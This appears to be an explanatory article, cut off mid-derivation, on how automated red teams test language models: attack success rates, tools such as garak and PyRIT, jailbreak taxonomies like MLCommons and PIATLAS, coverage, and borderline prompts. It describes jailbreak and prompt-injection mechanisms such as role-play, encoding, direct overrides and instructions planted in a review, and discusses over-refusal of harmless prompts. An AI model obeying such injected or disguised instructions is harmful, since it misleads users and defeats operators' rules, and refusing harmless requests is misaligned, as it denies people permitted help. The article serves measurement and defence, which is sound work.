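# How automated red teams catalogue, rank and report attacks on AI models

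## What an automated red-teaming test consists of

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses before someone hostile does. Automated red-teaming uses software for much of the attacking. In AI, the target is usually a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The attacking software is often a second language model, which can write thousands of hostile messages in the time a person needs to write a few. Developers use the results to find and fix faults before release, and researchers increasingly use them to claim that one model is safer than another.

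The name comes from Cold War simulations that the United States military ran in the 1960s to anticipate Soviet threats, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). The red team played the Soviet side. Computer security adopted the term, and AI developers followed. Their definitions differ in scope. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure, and *STAR* (2024) uses the same wording. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) also include updating the model to avoid the harmful outputs that red-teamers find.

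In that early paper, Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had 324 crowdworkers talk with its models and try to get harmful responses, which produced 38,961 attacks. In the same year, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used software instead of crowdworkers. One language model wrote questions, the target chatbot answered them, and a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) flagged the offensive answers. The models in both papers are long out of date, but automated tests still use the same three basic steps in a loop.

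### One test from start to finish

Suppose a publisher of detective novels runs a chatbot that talks with customers about its forty titles. The publisher's one rule is that the chatbot must never reveal the murderer. A tester wants to know how reliably the chatbot follows this rule.

She begins by writing down what an attacker would want to know in plain words, such as "Who is the murderer in *The Glass Orchard*?", and writes the same question for each of the other thirty-nine books. Each question is a base prompt, which is the request before any disguise. The model refuses all forty when she sends them unchanged.

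Next comes the attack, which is a recipe for changing a base prompt. The tester's software might recast each question as an item in a quiz for people who have already finished the book. Applying the recipe to the question about *The Glass Orchard* gives one attack instance, a concrete message ready to send. (Attacks that work by the same mechanism form an attack family, and there are many families.)

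The message goes to the target system, which is the model together with everything the publisher has put around it: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), any filters on incoming and outgoing text, and settings such as the temperature (which controls how random the replies are). Some of these parts are safeguards, which are anything meant to stop harmful output, from the model's training to refuse to the monitoring of customers' accounts. A test with a different filter has a different target, even if the model is the same.

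A judge then decides whether the attack succeeded. The judge can be a person, a rule or another model. Here a simple rule that searches the reply for the murderer's name might be enough. The judge has to compare the reply with the base prompt, because a chatbot that goes along with the quiz but names the wrong character hasn't revealed the murderer. A cruder judge that checks only whether the chatbot refused would count that reply as a success, and such errors carry over into the final figure.

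The software logs the base prompt, message, settings, reply and verdict so that someone else can check the verdict later. If the judge finds the murderer's name in the replies for ten of the forty books, the attack success rate (ASR) is 25% at one attempt per book.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the same procedure in symbols. Let P be a base prompt, τ the attack that transforms it, and L the target system with settings φ. The reply is R = L(τ(P); φ). The judge J(R; P) returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. With n base prompts and one attempt at each,

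ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(L(τ(Pᵢ); φ); Pᵢ).

The sum runs over base prompts, so the name "attack success rate" is slightly misleading, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out. An ASR is the share of attack *goals* that the attacker reached, which can be quite different from the share of individual attacks that worked. Suppose the software sends three versions of each of the forty quiz questions, 120 messages in all, and fifteen replies name a murderer, from twelve different books. The success rate is 12.5% if we count messages and 30% (twelve out of forty) if we count goals. The 30% is partly due to each book getting three chances, so an ASR means little unless the number of attempts is also reported.

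The publisher wants to know the bypass probability, which is the true chance that an attack of this kind gets through. The ASR is also only a rough estimate of that probability, because it is based on forty books with one reply each.

### Who writes the hostile text

In the spoiler test, the attacker is the customer using the model. A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to comply with a request its safeguards should block, and the user usually carries it out knowingly.

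Prompt injection can come from someone other than the user. Suppose the chatbot also reads customers' reviews to summarise them, and a rival bookseller plants a sentence in one review that instructs the chatbot to recommend his shop. The attack then misleads a customer who asks an innocent question and gets an advertisement in reply.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, calls this *indirect* prompt injection: the hostile text sits in a web page, a document or tool output that the model reads while working. In *direct* prompt injection, the user's own message tries to override instructions from the system's developer. The paper reserves "jailbreak" for attempts to get content that a general policy forbids, such as help with biological or cyber attacks. By these definitions the quiz trick would be a direct injection, because the rule about murderers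 is the publisher's own, but on the broader usage it is also a jailbreak. Because the labels overlap, who wrote the hostile text and where the model encountered it are better guides to what a given ASR covers.

A test of indirect injection has the same parts as the spoiler test. The attacker's goal is often an action, such as sending private data to an outsider or deleting a directory, so the judge has to examine what the system did as well as what it wrote. The attack also has to be placed somewhere a real attacker could plausibly reach. Wallace and colleagues allow their attacker to alter a single tool response or a limited set of unprivileged files. They reject attacks that go beyond this, since a real attacker may control part of a web page but is unlikely to control the search tool that fetches it. In training, they reward the defending model for finishing the user's original task as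 well as for resisting the attack. Otherwise, a system that ignored every web page would look perfectly secure.

### What the tools automate

Several open tools package these steps. One is garak, which the chip maker NVIDIA maintains. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (*garak*, 2024) modelled it on Nmap, a program that scans computer networks by sending packets and analysing the responses. A "generator" is the target, which can be anything that takes in text and returns text. A "probe" sends prompts, up to thousands in a run, that aim at one kind of failure. A "detector" is the judge, either a search for tell-tale words or a trained classifier. Optional "buffs" change the prompts before they reach the target, for example by paraphrasing them. The program records each prompt with its reply and the detector's result, and keeps a separate "hitlog" of the prompts that produced a failure.

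Microsoft's PyRIT similarly converts a stock of base prompts into many variants, submits them in bulk, stores the replies and scores them. Microsoft (2025) has since built it into a commercial product, the AI Red Teaming Agent in its Foundry service. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) assessed how well PyRIT tests agents, which are systems that act through tools as well as answer questions. In a statement reported by SecurityWeek, Microsoft told users that PyRIT is "not a replacement for manual red teaming", but that it does tedious work for specialists and points to areas that deserve a closer look.

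### People, programs and mixtures of the two

In manual red-teaming, people write the attacks and usually read the replies, while in a fully automated test software does both. Many tests combine the two. According to *PyRIT* (2024), when Microsoft was preparing its Phi-3 models for release, its red team spent six weeks assembling datasets of hundreds of prompts, then used the PyRIT tool to expand the datasets and submit the prompts.

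The most obvious advantage of automation is volume. Perez and colleagues generated half a million questions in their simplest experiment and found 18,444 that drew an offensive reply, while the 324 people in the Anthropic study wrote fewer than 39,000 attacks in total. Automated tests are also easier to repeat, because software can send the same list to a later model under the same settings more exactly than a group of people could.

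Automated testing loses some inventiveness. Perez and colleagues also trained their attacking model by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards whatever works. The model came to rely on a single trick, asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) reports that researchers more widely consider automated pipelines limited in creativity and coverage, and think they still need people. A practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) said people are needed at the start, in fields where no data or templates exist yet and experts have to supply the seeds from which a tool can work.

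People repeat themselves too. In the Anthropic study, about 50 of the 324 workers produced some 80% of the attacks. Pay depended on the number of tasks completed, and a few workers filled in one insult template over and over. None of the workers tried to get harmful code out of models that had been partly trained on code.

The published comparisons favour automated red-teaming over manual work, though each has a weakness. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that, in challenges on a platform called Crucible, users who automated at least some of their work succeeded in 69.5% of cases, against 47.6% for purely manual attempts. Full automation reached 76.9% and mixed approaches 63.1%. But users chose their own methods, and only 3–5% of them automated anything, so the gap may be partly due to the skill of people who write scripts. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming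 for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 47 validated failures for its own system and 12 for human experts with the same number of queries, but it compared them on only one model.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI report that GPT-Red, a model built to attack other models, broke far more scenarios from a 2025 indirect prompt injection competition than the human competitors had. Some of that advantage probably comes from trying draft attacks on the defending model. GPT-5.5, a general model, roughly matched the humans when it had to produce a single attack, and did better when it could test drafts first.

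*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains why comparisons between human and automated attackers are hard to score. Open competitions attract beginners as well as experts, so the average human attempt understates what a skilled person can do. Automating an attempt also takes almost no effort, and programs often make orders of magnitude more attempts than people, so success per attempt is a poor way to compare them. It seems safe to say that good automated attackers now match or beat typical human ones on tasks with a clear goal. These comparisons barely test whether automated attackers can also detect kinds of failure that nobody thought to specify.

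There is less evidence on methods that combine human and automated work. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) found that people who kept editing machine-suggested prompts tended to succeed more often (a correlation of 0.79), but the study had only eleven participants, so this is weak evidence at most.

### Finding a failure and measuring how often it happens

A red-team test can show that a failure exists or measure how often failures occur, and these purposes call for different designs. A single verified example is enough to show that a failure exists. If the chatbot names the murderer in *The Glass Orchard* once, the publisher knows that the chatbot can break the rule. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticisms of ASRs because it makes no claim about frequency. Measuring how often failures occur also requires a denominator, which means specifying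 the set of attacks being counted.

To answer that, the tester has to define a population before she starts. Chouldechova and colleagues ask for a precise criterion of success, a distribution of goals from which the base prompts come, and the conditions of the test, such as what the attacker knows and how many tries he gets. The publisher could count an attack as successful if the reply names the murderer, give all forty titles equal weight, and send one quiz message per title at the chatbot's normal settings. The 25% from the earlier test is meaningful because it measures something defined in this way.

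Suppose the same tester goes hunting for a weak spot instead. She tries five ideas on *The Glass Orchard*, and all of them fail. Then she tries the quiz, which works, and sends thirty variations of it, of which twenty-seven succeed. Her success rate is 27 out of 35 messages, or 77%. If she had sent three hundred variations and the same share had worked, it would have been 89% for the same chatbot. The percentage depends on how soon she found the weak spot and how long she stayed there, and it covers only one book out of forty. The hunt succeeded, but its statistics are nearly useless because a good search concentrates attempts where they work.

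Real tests show the same effect. *PyRIT* warns that its percentages of harmful replies from the Phi-3 models are "inflated" because the red team crafted the prompts to elicit harm. In experiments by Perez and colleagues, half a million questions from an untrained attacker drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time, while an attacker that had learned to ask about invisibility drew them from the same chatbot more than 40% of the time. Both rates are correct for the questions asked, but they don't measure how often an ordinary user would get an offensive reply, because nobody sampled ordinary users' questions.

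The choice of attacks can change whether a safeguard appears to work. Anthropic had earlier found that showing a model fourteen examples of good conduct made its output less toxic on a fixed list of prompts. Ganguli and colleagues saw no discernible benefit from the same examples when live red-teamers attacked the model. They suggest that the fixed prompts may have been less adversarial.

A test built for measurement has the opposite weakness: it can miss what a hunt would find. If one in 10,000 of a population of attacks succeeds, a random sample of 300 has a 97% chance of containing no successes (0.9999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97). An attacker who searches and learns from each reply might find a successful attack in an afternoon, and could then reuse it as often as he liked. Perez and colleagues rightly treat a clean result only as evidence of low risk on the distribution of cases that the testers tried.

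## How attacks are sorted into families

In the spoiler test, the tester got murderers' names out of the chatbot by posing her questions as quiz items. The attack's family depends on what the catalogue sorts by. A catalogue sorted by harm would group it with other attempts to extract secrets. One sorted by mechanism, meaning how an attack changes the base prompt to get it past the safeguards, would group it with role-play and other invented settings. Some catalogues sort by the access an attacker needs, which may be just a chat window or may include the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). Others sort by channel, such as the user's own message or a web page the model reads.

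*Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) makes a less obvious choice and sorts attacks by the safeguard they have to beat. Its four "checkpoints" differ in whether the safeguard inspects the input or the output, and in whether it looks for literal wording or for intent.

Sorting attacks by harm helps people decide which topics need stricter rules. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, limits its scope by harm, covering only help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. Sorting by mechanism is more useful to an engineer repairing a filter, because a filter that misses coded text will probably miss it whatever the text is about.

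A list that mixes the axes can count the same attack more than once. Suppose the publisher's tester has collected twenty successful attacks and files them under "spoilers", "role-play" and "hidden in a review". Spoilers are a harm, role-play is a mechanism and a review is a channel, so a single attack can belong under all three headings. For example, a reviewer might plant a scene in which the chatbot plays the detective and names the killer. If fourteen of the attacks produced spoilers, nine used role-play and six came through reviews, the list has twenty-nine entries for twenty attacks.

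If an analyst sorts twenty attacks into families and allows only one family per attack, she has to choose where to put any attack that fits several. Nine of the twenty use role-play, but only two of those fit no other family, so her count for role-play could be anything from two to nine. If she counts nine, a colleague who sorts the same attacks differently next month might count two and report that role-play has fallen by more than three quarters.

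To fix this, the tester can keep the axes separate and give every attack one value on each. An attack might be labelled "spoiler" on one axis, "role-play" on another and "review" on a third. The counts on each axis then add up to twenty, and the tester can cross two axes in a grid to see, for example, whether role-play works better for spoilers than for insults.

### The MLCommons taxonomy

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes machine-learning benchmarks, has made the most explicit attempt to sort jailbreaks by mechanism. For its first jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5 of October 2025, it ran publicly known attacks against a range of models. The consortium published a follow-up paper in February 2026, *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, in which Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) describe the labels on those attacks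 as largely descriptive or ad hoc. They point out that without fixed categories, a model may look more robust merely because the mix of attacks has changed. The follow-up, numbered 0.7, therefore contains a taxonomy and a method but no scores, and MLCommons stressed in its announcement that it was not a benchmark release.

The taxonomy sorts all attacks by how the attacker manipulates a single prompt to make a model break its safety rules. The harm, which MLCommons calls the hazard, is a separate axis. Attackers can use the same mechanism for many hazards and different mechanisms for the same hazard.

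Maple and colleagues set six requirements, each of which guards against a particular way for a benchmark to go wrong:

1. *Prompt-only scope.* The taxonomy covers manipulations of one message. If a benchmark also included poisoned training data, nobody could tell whether a failure came from the prompt or from the training.
2. *Mechanism at the top level.* A heading such as "policy evasion" describes an outcome. It would lump coded text together with reworded text and hide which defence had failed.
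3. *One leaf per attack instance.* A leaf is a category with no further subdivisions. Filing a prompt under two leaves inflates the coverage figures and spoils comparisons between releases.
4. *One splitting rule at each branching point.* If some branches divide by intent and others by format, a new attack may have several plausible homes.
5. *Runnable examples.* Each category needs concrete prompts that somebody can send to a model. A category like "indirect reasoning abuse" is too vague to test.
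6. *Coverage of the major families.* A benchmark full of role-play can omit the attacks behind many real failures.

They also rated eight earlier taxonomies of prompt attacks against these six requirements. The best of the eight met three, and their own met all six. They wrote the requirements for the job their taxonomy had to do, so the comparison favors it.

To build the taxonomy, the researchers first searched academic databases and practitioners' collections for attacks made public between 2015 and 2025. They classified reusable kinds of attack, since a single handcrafted prompt may never recur. They then alternated between drafting a tree top-down, from what security specialists already knew, and testing it bottom-up, by trying to place every collected attack in it. They flagged any attack that fitted two branches, fitted none, or turned a branch into a catch-all.

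Suppose a draft contains a leaf called "disguised text", and the bottom-up pass puts both deliberate misspellings and Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, there. A misspelling changes the surface of a word, while Base64 changes how the whole text is represented, so the leaf mixes two mechanisms. The team first sharpens the definitions, and splits or merges branches only if that isn't enough. After every change, they sort the whole collection again, because a new boundary can exclude an attack that used to fit.

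If an attack still doesn't fit any family, the team writes down what is new about it, proposes a new branch of the tree, and looks for other attacks that use the same trick. They keep the branch only if it explains something the old tree didn't. Their example is an attack that exploits the limited length of text a model can handle, which has little to do with how the request is worded.

Attacks can be subdivided forever, so a taxonomy needs a stopping rule. Maple and colleagues stop when a full pass through the collection produces no new branch, split or merge, when no two branches describe the same mechanism, when every leaf has a real example, and when every collected attack belongs to exactly one leaf. They also require, more loosely, that the tree stay small enough to use, that practitioners understand its distinctions, and that it cover current attacks well enough.

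The resulting tree has four families, eight categories and seventeen leaves.

| Family | What the attacker changes | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | The wording or spelling, while the meaning stays the same | Plain perturbations; transfer perturbations |
| Encoding abuse | How the text is represented or packaged | Encoding and Unicode tricks; wrappers and schemas |
| Overt carriers | The instructions around the request, in plain view | Direct overrides; role-play and templates |
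| Composition and ordering | How the parts of the prompt fit together | Content framing and deception; fragment assembly |

Unicode is the standard that assigns a number to every written character, including some invisible ones. A wrapper or schema is a rigid format placed around the request, such as a form with fields. A direct override is an instruction to the model to disregard its rules. Fragment assembly splits a request into pieces that look harmless on their own.

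The way Maple and colleagues split the perturbation family seems to break their own rule that membership should depend only on observable properties of the prompt. Plain perturbations are edits that a person makes by hand for one prompt, while transfer perturbations come from automated rewriting or long probing campaigns and work on many prompts. This distinction depends on how the attacker produced the text, but a synonym swapped in by hand can look exactly like one swapped in by software, so an annotator who sees only the finished prompt would have to guess. *Guarding the Guardrails* has a similar complication, because it groups fifty techniques into seven families by primary mechanism but adds an optional eighth category for automatic attacks.

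The taxonomy deliberately leaves out attacks that unfold over several turns, indirect prompt injection, tampering with training, break-ins to the surrounding computer systems, and schemes that mainly deceive people. Some of these matter a great deal in practice. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) describe tests at Cisco in which adding multi-turn attacks to single-turn ones changed the models' ranking. Maple and colleagues accept that multi-turn attacks are an important threat, but argue that they are harder to label and to test under controlled conditions because each message depends on the previous reply.

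### From the tree to the benchmark

Each kind of attack in a taxonomy can be worded in an enormous number of ways. MLCommons uses three tiers to decide what goes into the benchmark. It reports results on the Tier 1 mechanisms, which it chooses using evidence from the literature, trying to balance breadth against the quality of the implementations. Tiers 2 and 3 give researchers wider coverage and provide candidates for later releases.

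Maple, Yucel and colleagues published the first benchmark to use the tree, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, in October 2026. They crossed the two axes properly by transforming 24 base prompts from each of eleven hazards with attacks from the taxonomy. In principle they wanted at least one attack for every leaf, but for this release they settled for at least one leaf in each of the eight categories and implemented twelve attacks. Since each attack belongs to one leaf, at least five of the seventeen leaves had no attack. They dropped the only attack in the content-framing category because their automated judge couldn't handle it, so the published results cover seven categories.

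In this test, the rate of unsafe replies varied more by attack mechanism than by topic. On average across eight models, role-play attacks produced unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, and wrappers and schemas did so 32.8% of the time. The rates for encoding tricks, direct overrides and both kinds of perturbation were between 12.0% and 14.9%. Across the eleven hazards, the rates under attack ranged only from 14.8% to 22.7%. The judge flagged more than a third of safe replies as unsafe, so the absolute rates are not very reliable. If it errs more on some formats than on others, its errors could also explain part of the gaps between categories.

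A different role-play attack, or the same one with other settings, could also give a figure quite different from 35.7%, so that figure doesn't measure the strength of role-play in general. The eleven attacks are spread over seven categories, and most categories have only one or two. The team had tried various settings for each attack on three development models and kept the settings that worked best. The low rate for encoding is also ambiguous because, as Maple and colleagues point out, a model that can't decode a message will answer harmlessly for reasons that have nothing to do with safety.

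The categories also directly affect the results. When an attack produced a garbled prompt, the October team replaced the prompt with a valid one from another attack in the same category. This is reasonable only if attacks in the same category succeed at similar rates. Outsiders can't check whether they do, because MLCommons publishes the taxonomy but keeps the list of attacks secret so that developers don't train their models against it.

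### Attacks that combine several mechanisms

Each prompt must have exactly one leaf, a rule that is hard to apply to compound attacks. Suppose an attacker translates a spoiler question into Portuguese, encodes the translation, and places the result in a scene where the chatbot plays a retired detective. The scene belongs under role-play, in the overt-carriers family, but the encoding belongs under encoding tricks, in a different family. It is unclear where the translation belongs, because the February paper lists translation among the strategies a taxonomy should cover but also puts multilingual and cross-lingual attacks outside the scope of this release.

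Maple and colleagues would file the prompt by its dominant mechanism. If none clearly dominates, they leave the prompt out and reserve it for a future version. This makes the stopping rule easier to satisfy than it appears, because the collection excludes some of the attacks that would not fit a single leaf.

One way to find which mechanism dominates an attack is to remove its parts one at a time. Say the full attack succeeds on 40 of 100 base prompts. If it succeeds on 8 without the role-play, 35 without the encoding and 38 without the translation, role-play is the dominant mechanism. The same attack can have a different dominant mechanism on another target. If a second system's input filter searches for forbidden words in plain text, removing the encoding might cut the successes from 40 to 2, while removing the role-play cuts them only to 30.

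This complicates the single-label rule. If the label depends on experiments, it applies only to an attack on a particular target, and a benchmark that compares many models would have to file one prompt in several places. If the label depends only on reading the prompt, it stays fixed, but then "dominant" means something like "most conspicuous", and the most conspicuous part may not be the one that makes the attack succeed. Sometimes no mechanism is dominant, because every part is necessary and removing any one of them brings the successes to zero.

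Giving each attack a single label still has several advantages. Category counts add up to the total, two organisations can check whether they label the same prompt alike, and a benchmark can draw equal numbers of attacks from each category. A release can also be compared with the previous one, provided that the categories keep their meaning. MLCommons tries to ensure this by adding new categories at the lowest level of its taxonomy without moving the old ones.

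Several labels can describe an attack more accurately than one. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports that, in the work behind PIATLAS, a taxonomy of prompt injections, the median template in curated collections combined three techniques from two classes. If jailbreaks are similar, a typical one also combines techniques, and giving it a single label leaves most of them out. According to the *Taxonomies Tab* of 0DIN, a disclosure programme that collects jailbreak reports, each report can carry one or more labels, and each label has three nested levels: category, strategy and technique.

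Counting one attack under several techniques makes success rates harder to interpret. If the Portuguese attack counts as a success for role-play, encoding and translation, translation is credited with a success to which it may have contributed nothing. A technique that is usually combined with an effective one will look effective too.

It may also be worth recording the order of the parts. Translating the question before encoding it gives a string that decodes to readable Portuguese, but encoding it first gives the translator letters and digits that it can't translate. The two recipes have the same three labels, but only the first works as intended. A judge that has to decode a reply also needs the order so that it can undo the steps in reverse.

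For automated testing, it is probably best to record every transformation in an attack and also give the attack a single label. The software applies the transformations itself, so it can log them in order without extra work. Testers can then use a published rule to choose the single label for the headline table, and anyone who dislikes the rule can recount from the log. The MLCommons stopping rules already allow this to a limited extent, because they permit multiple labels in branches where the designers have planned for them. When people write prompts by hand, someone has to identify the parts afterwards, and labellers are likely to disagree more as the number of labels grows.

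### Other ways to build a catalogue

Computer security has a tradition of shared catalogues, and the best-known one for AI is MITRE ATLAS. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, modelled it on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of how intruders behave in computer networks. The top level of ATLAS consists of tactics, which are an attacker's aims at various points in an operation, such as gathering information, gaining access or stealing data. Below the tactics are many techniques, such as jailbreaking a language model, and ATLAS illustrates them with real incidents.

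ATLAS's design makes sense for a security team that wants to reconstruct an intrusion from start to finish or check its defences at each stage. It can place a jailbreak in a chain of events, which the MLCommons tree can't do. But ATLAS is little help to someone who wants to know whether a model is weaker against role-play or encoding, because it counts both as jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues make a similar complaint about frameworks that sort threats by system component or development stage. Such frameworks put prompt attacks next to poisoned training data, which requires entirely different tests.

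A catalogue can also be built from what attackers actually do. In 2024, Jiang, Rao and colleagues built WildTeaming, which searched logs of real conversations between users and chatbots for jailbreak tactics and used software to group similar ones into about 5,700 clusters. The method's main advantage is that nobody has to think of the tactics in advance. However, the conversations involved models that are now obsolete. Clusters are also poor units for counting, because their number depends on how similar two tactics must be for the software to merge them, and new data can shift the boundaries. Damianakis and Psounis raise a related objection, that superficial edits can inflate scores that measure the diversity of attacks by distances between texts.

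0DIN's *Jailbreak Taxonomy* is also based on practice, but as attackers describe it. It draws on *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, a study of why and how people attack language models, and arranges the findings in three nested levels. Having fewer categories makes it easier for a person to use, though red-teamers' accounts of what they do may differ from what appears in logs.

PIATLAS is closest in approach to the MLCommons tree, but it covers the indirect prompt injections that MLCommons excludes. It classifies attacks only by how the attacker constructs the planted instruction, not by the channel, the attacker's goal or the method of generation, so the same trick counts as one technique whether it appears in an email or on a web page. The version that Damianakis and Psounis used has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques.

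The six classes come from a simplified account of how a language model gets from text to action, and each class targets one step. The model has to read the text, attribute it to a source, recognise it as an instruction and rank it against other instructions, weigh the reasons for complying, judge the request in its situation, and choose a form of response. For example, a sentence in a customer's review that poses as a note from the publisher targets how the model attributes text to a source. A claim that a refund will expire in five minutes targets how it weighs the reasons for complying.

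Damianakis and Psounis describe the sequence as a functional abstraction and don't claim that a model performs the steps in this order. Some evidence supports individual steps. They cite research in which text written in a user's style looked like user text in the model's internal representations, even when it was inside markers for tool output. The degree of this confusion predicted whether the attack worked. This gives the source-attribution class a firmer basis than similarity between prompts.

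It is less clear whether PIATLAS avoids the problem of compounds. Its classes aren't supposed to overlap, so that each success can be attributed to one class, but the typical injection belongs to two. Damianakis and Psounis avoid this difficulty in their experiments by using one sub-technique per injection, and leave combinations for later. That leaves many combinations untested, since there are 5,984 ways to choose three of the 34 techniques (34 × 33 × 32 ÷ 6), even ignoring order.

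### Coverage

A catalogue makes it possible to ask how much of it a test has touched. This is coverage, and there are two versions that are easy to confuse. MLCommons counts a category as covered if the benchmark includes an attack from it. Damianakis and Psounis count a technique only if at least one injection that uses it *succeeds*:

technique coverage = (techniques with at least one success) ÷ (techniques in the catalogue).

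Suppose a tester tries all 34 PIATLAS techniques on a well-defended target and five of them work. Her coverage is 100% if it counts the techniques she tried and 15% if it counts those that worked. The 15% suggests that the target's defences are good, but if a rival's software got eleven techniques to work on the same target, it would suggest that her attacks were weak. A report should therefore give both coverage figures.

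Coverage matters because an attack success rate (ASR) can be high even when the attacks exploit the same vulnerabilities repeatedly. Damianakis and Psounis cite an example from ASPIRE, another automated red-teaming system. A search that kept refining whatever had worked reached an ASR of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that kept trying new things reached 40.0% and found 81. Defences can also rank differently on the two measures. PI-Guard lowered the ASR more than two competing defences, but one of those, MELON, removed more of the distinct vulnerabilities. None of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

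Repetition among attacks also affects training. In one experiment that Damianakis and Psounis describe, developers trained a model to resist machine-generated attacks that clustered around two templates. The success rate of a family of attacks that it had not seen in training rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

The argument for coverage has a simple mathematical form. Let C be the set of attack classes in a catalogue, and let R_c be the share of scenarios in which a target withstands a determined attacker who uses only class c. An attacker needs just one class that works, so robustness depends on the weakest:

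robustness = min R_c over all c in C.

A test that covers only some classes of attack gives the target's lowest score among those classes. That score can't be lower than its lowest score across all classes, and it will be higher whenever the test omits the class the target withstands least often. If a target withstands 95%, 90% and 88% of attacks in three classes and 40% in a fourth, a test that omits the fourth gives a score of 88% instead of 40%.

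Letting the attacker adapt doesn't necessarily solve this. Damianakis and Psounis cite results in which Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios at 150 attempts. It withstood an attacker limited to one technique, imitating the structure of a conversation, in only 36%. The general attacker apparently didn't use that technique to its full effect. Static agent benchmarks have a cruder version of the problem because they test only two to four of the six PIATLAS classes.

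Coverage is easy to inflate, though. It depends on which level of the catalogue is counted, since one success in each of the six classes gives 100% coverage of classes but possibly less than 5% coverage of the 132 sub-techniques. It also can't fall as the attacker makes more attempts, and a technique that worked once in a thousand tries counts as much as one that works every time. A coverage figure therefore needs the level and the number of attempts beside it. It supplements the ASR but doesn't replace it.

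A more basic limit is that the catalogue itself may be incomplete. Let C* be the set of all classes of attack that exist, including those nobody has described. Testing every class in C closes the gap between S and C, but not the gap between C and C*. The same inequality applies to C and C*, so the minimum over the catalogue can't be lower than the true minimum and may be much higher. Coverage measures only how much of the catalogue has been tested, and nobody knows what share of all attacks the catalogue contains.

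There is reason to suspect that the catalogue misses more than a negligible share of attacks. The MLCommons collection consists largely of attacks published in English by 2025, and an attacker with a valuable technique has good reason to keep it secret. The PIATLAS work found that attackers facing a live defence relied on obfuscation, social engineering and imitated structure far more often than curated collections would suggest. The catalogue did include those mechanisms, but the finding shows how much a collection can differ from what attackers do in practice.

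A team can partly check whether its catalogue is complete by freezing it, asking skilled people who haven't seen it to attack the system, and counting how many of their successful attacks fit none of its lowest-level categories. If three of fifty don't fit, the catalogue is incomplete, and those three show roughly what is missing. If all fifty fit, that is mildly reassuring, but the attackers have probably read the same papers as the people who built the catalogue and may overlook the same attacks.

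## Borderline prompts and how they are documented

An ASR makes sense only if the policy forbids what the base prompts ask for. Everyone at the publishing house would agree that the policy forbids answering "Who is the murderer in *The Glass Orchard*?" But suppose a customer asks, "Is the gardener innocent?" Two editors who have read the book and know the publisher's rule can still disagree. One thinks the chatbot may answer, because clearing one suspect doesn't name the killer. The other points out that the book has only five suspects, so four such questions are enough to find the killer.

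The gardener question is a borderline prompt, a request that informed people could disagree about complying with because the policy they are all applying doesn't settle the case. Three other kinds of prompt are easy to mistake for borderline ones.

A borderline prompt is close to the line that the policy draws between what a model should answer and what it should refuse. Some harmless prompts are far from that line but sound dangerous. *aiXamine* (2025), a platform for testing language models, gives the example "how to kill a Python process", which is a question about stopping a computer program. Anyone who knows the phrase will agree that a model should answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs from an Unveiling Perspective of Safety* (2025) describes over-refusal as harmless prompts approaching or crossing a different line, the one a model has learned to draw between safe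 and harmful. People sometimes call such prompts borderline because models refuse them, which confuses the model's line with the policy's.

A harmful prompt in disguise can also look borderline at first. The quiz item from the spoiler test reads like a harmless game, but without the quiz it is a plain request for the murderer's name, and the editors agree that it is. It is therefore better to label the base prompt before applying any attack to it.

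Dual-use requests are harder to separate from borderline ones. "How do I open a locked filing cabinet without the key?" is harmless when the cabinet's owner asks it, and less so when the question comes from someone alone in a colleague's office. *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark on national security and public safety, describes a much more serious case, in which the capabilities needed to develop a chemical weapon may also serve chemical protection. In dual-use requests, the missing information is about the person asking. A policy can still settle whether a chatbot should answer. If a hardware shop's policy tells its chatbot to assume that customers own their locks unless they say otherwise, informed people will agree that it should answer the cabinet question. If the policy doesn't mention ownership, the same question is both dual-use and borderline.

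### An audit of 160 "harmful" prompts

Chouldechova and colleagues looked for borderline prompts among 160 base prompts that Chu and colleagues published in 2024 to compare jailbreaks. The set has ten prompts for each of sixteen kinds of violation, drawn from the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Each prompt is supposed to be a request that a model should refuse.

Chu and colleagues sent the prompts to each model once with no attack applied, and reported success rates between 0.31 (for Llama 2 7B Chat) and 0.52 (for Vicuna 7B). In some categories, such as adult content, the rates reached 0.8 or more. Llama 2 7B Chat was one of the safest models in the comparison, and it's odd that a model trained to refuse harmful requests complied with almost a third of them without any attack.

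Either the model is very unsafe or many of the prompts aren't harmful, and the success rate alone can't tell us which. Let h be the share of prompts that are really harmful, a the model's compliance rate on those, and b its compliance rate on the rest. If the judge counts every compliant reply as a success, then

untransformed success rate = h·a + (1 − h)·b.

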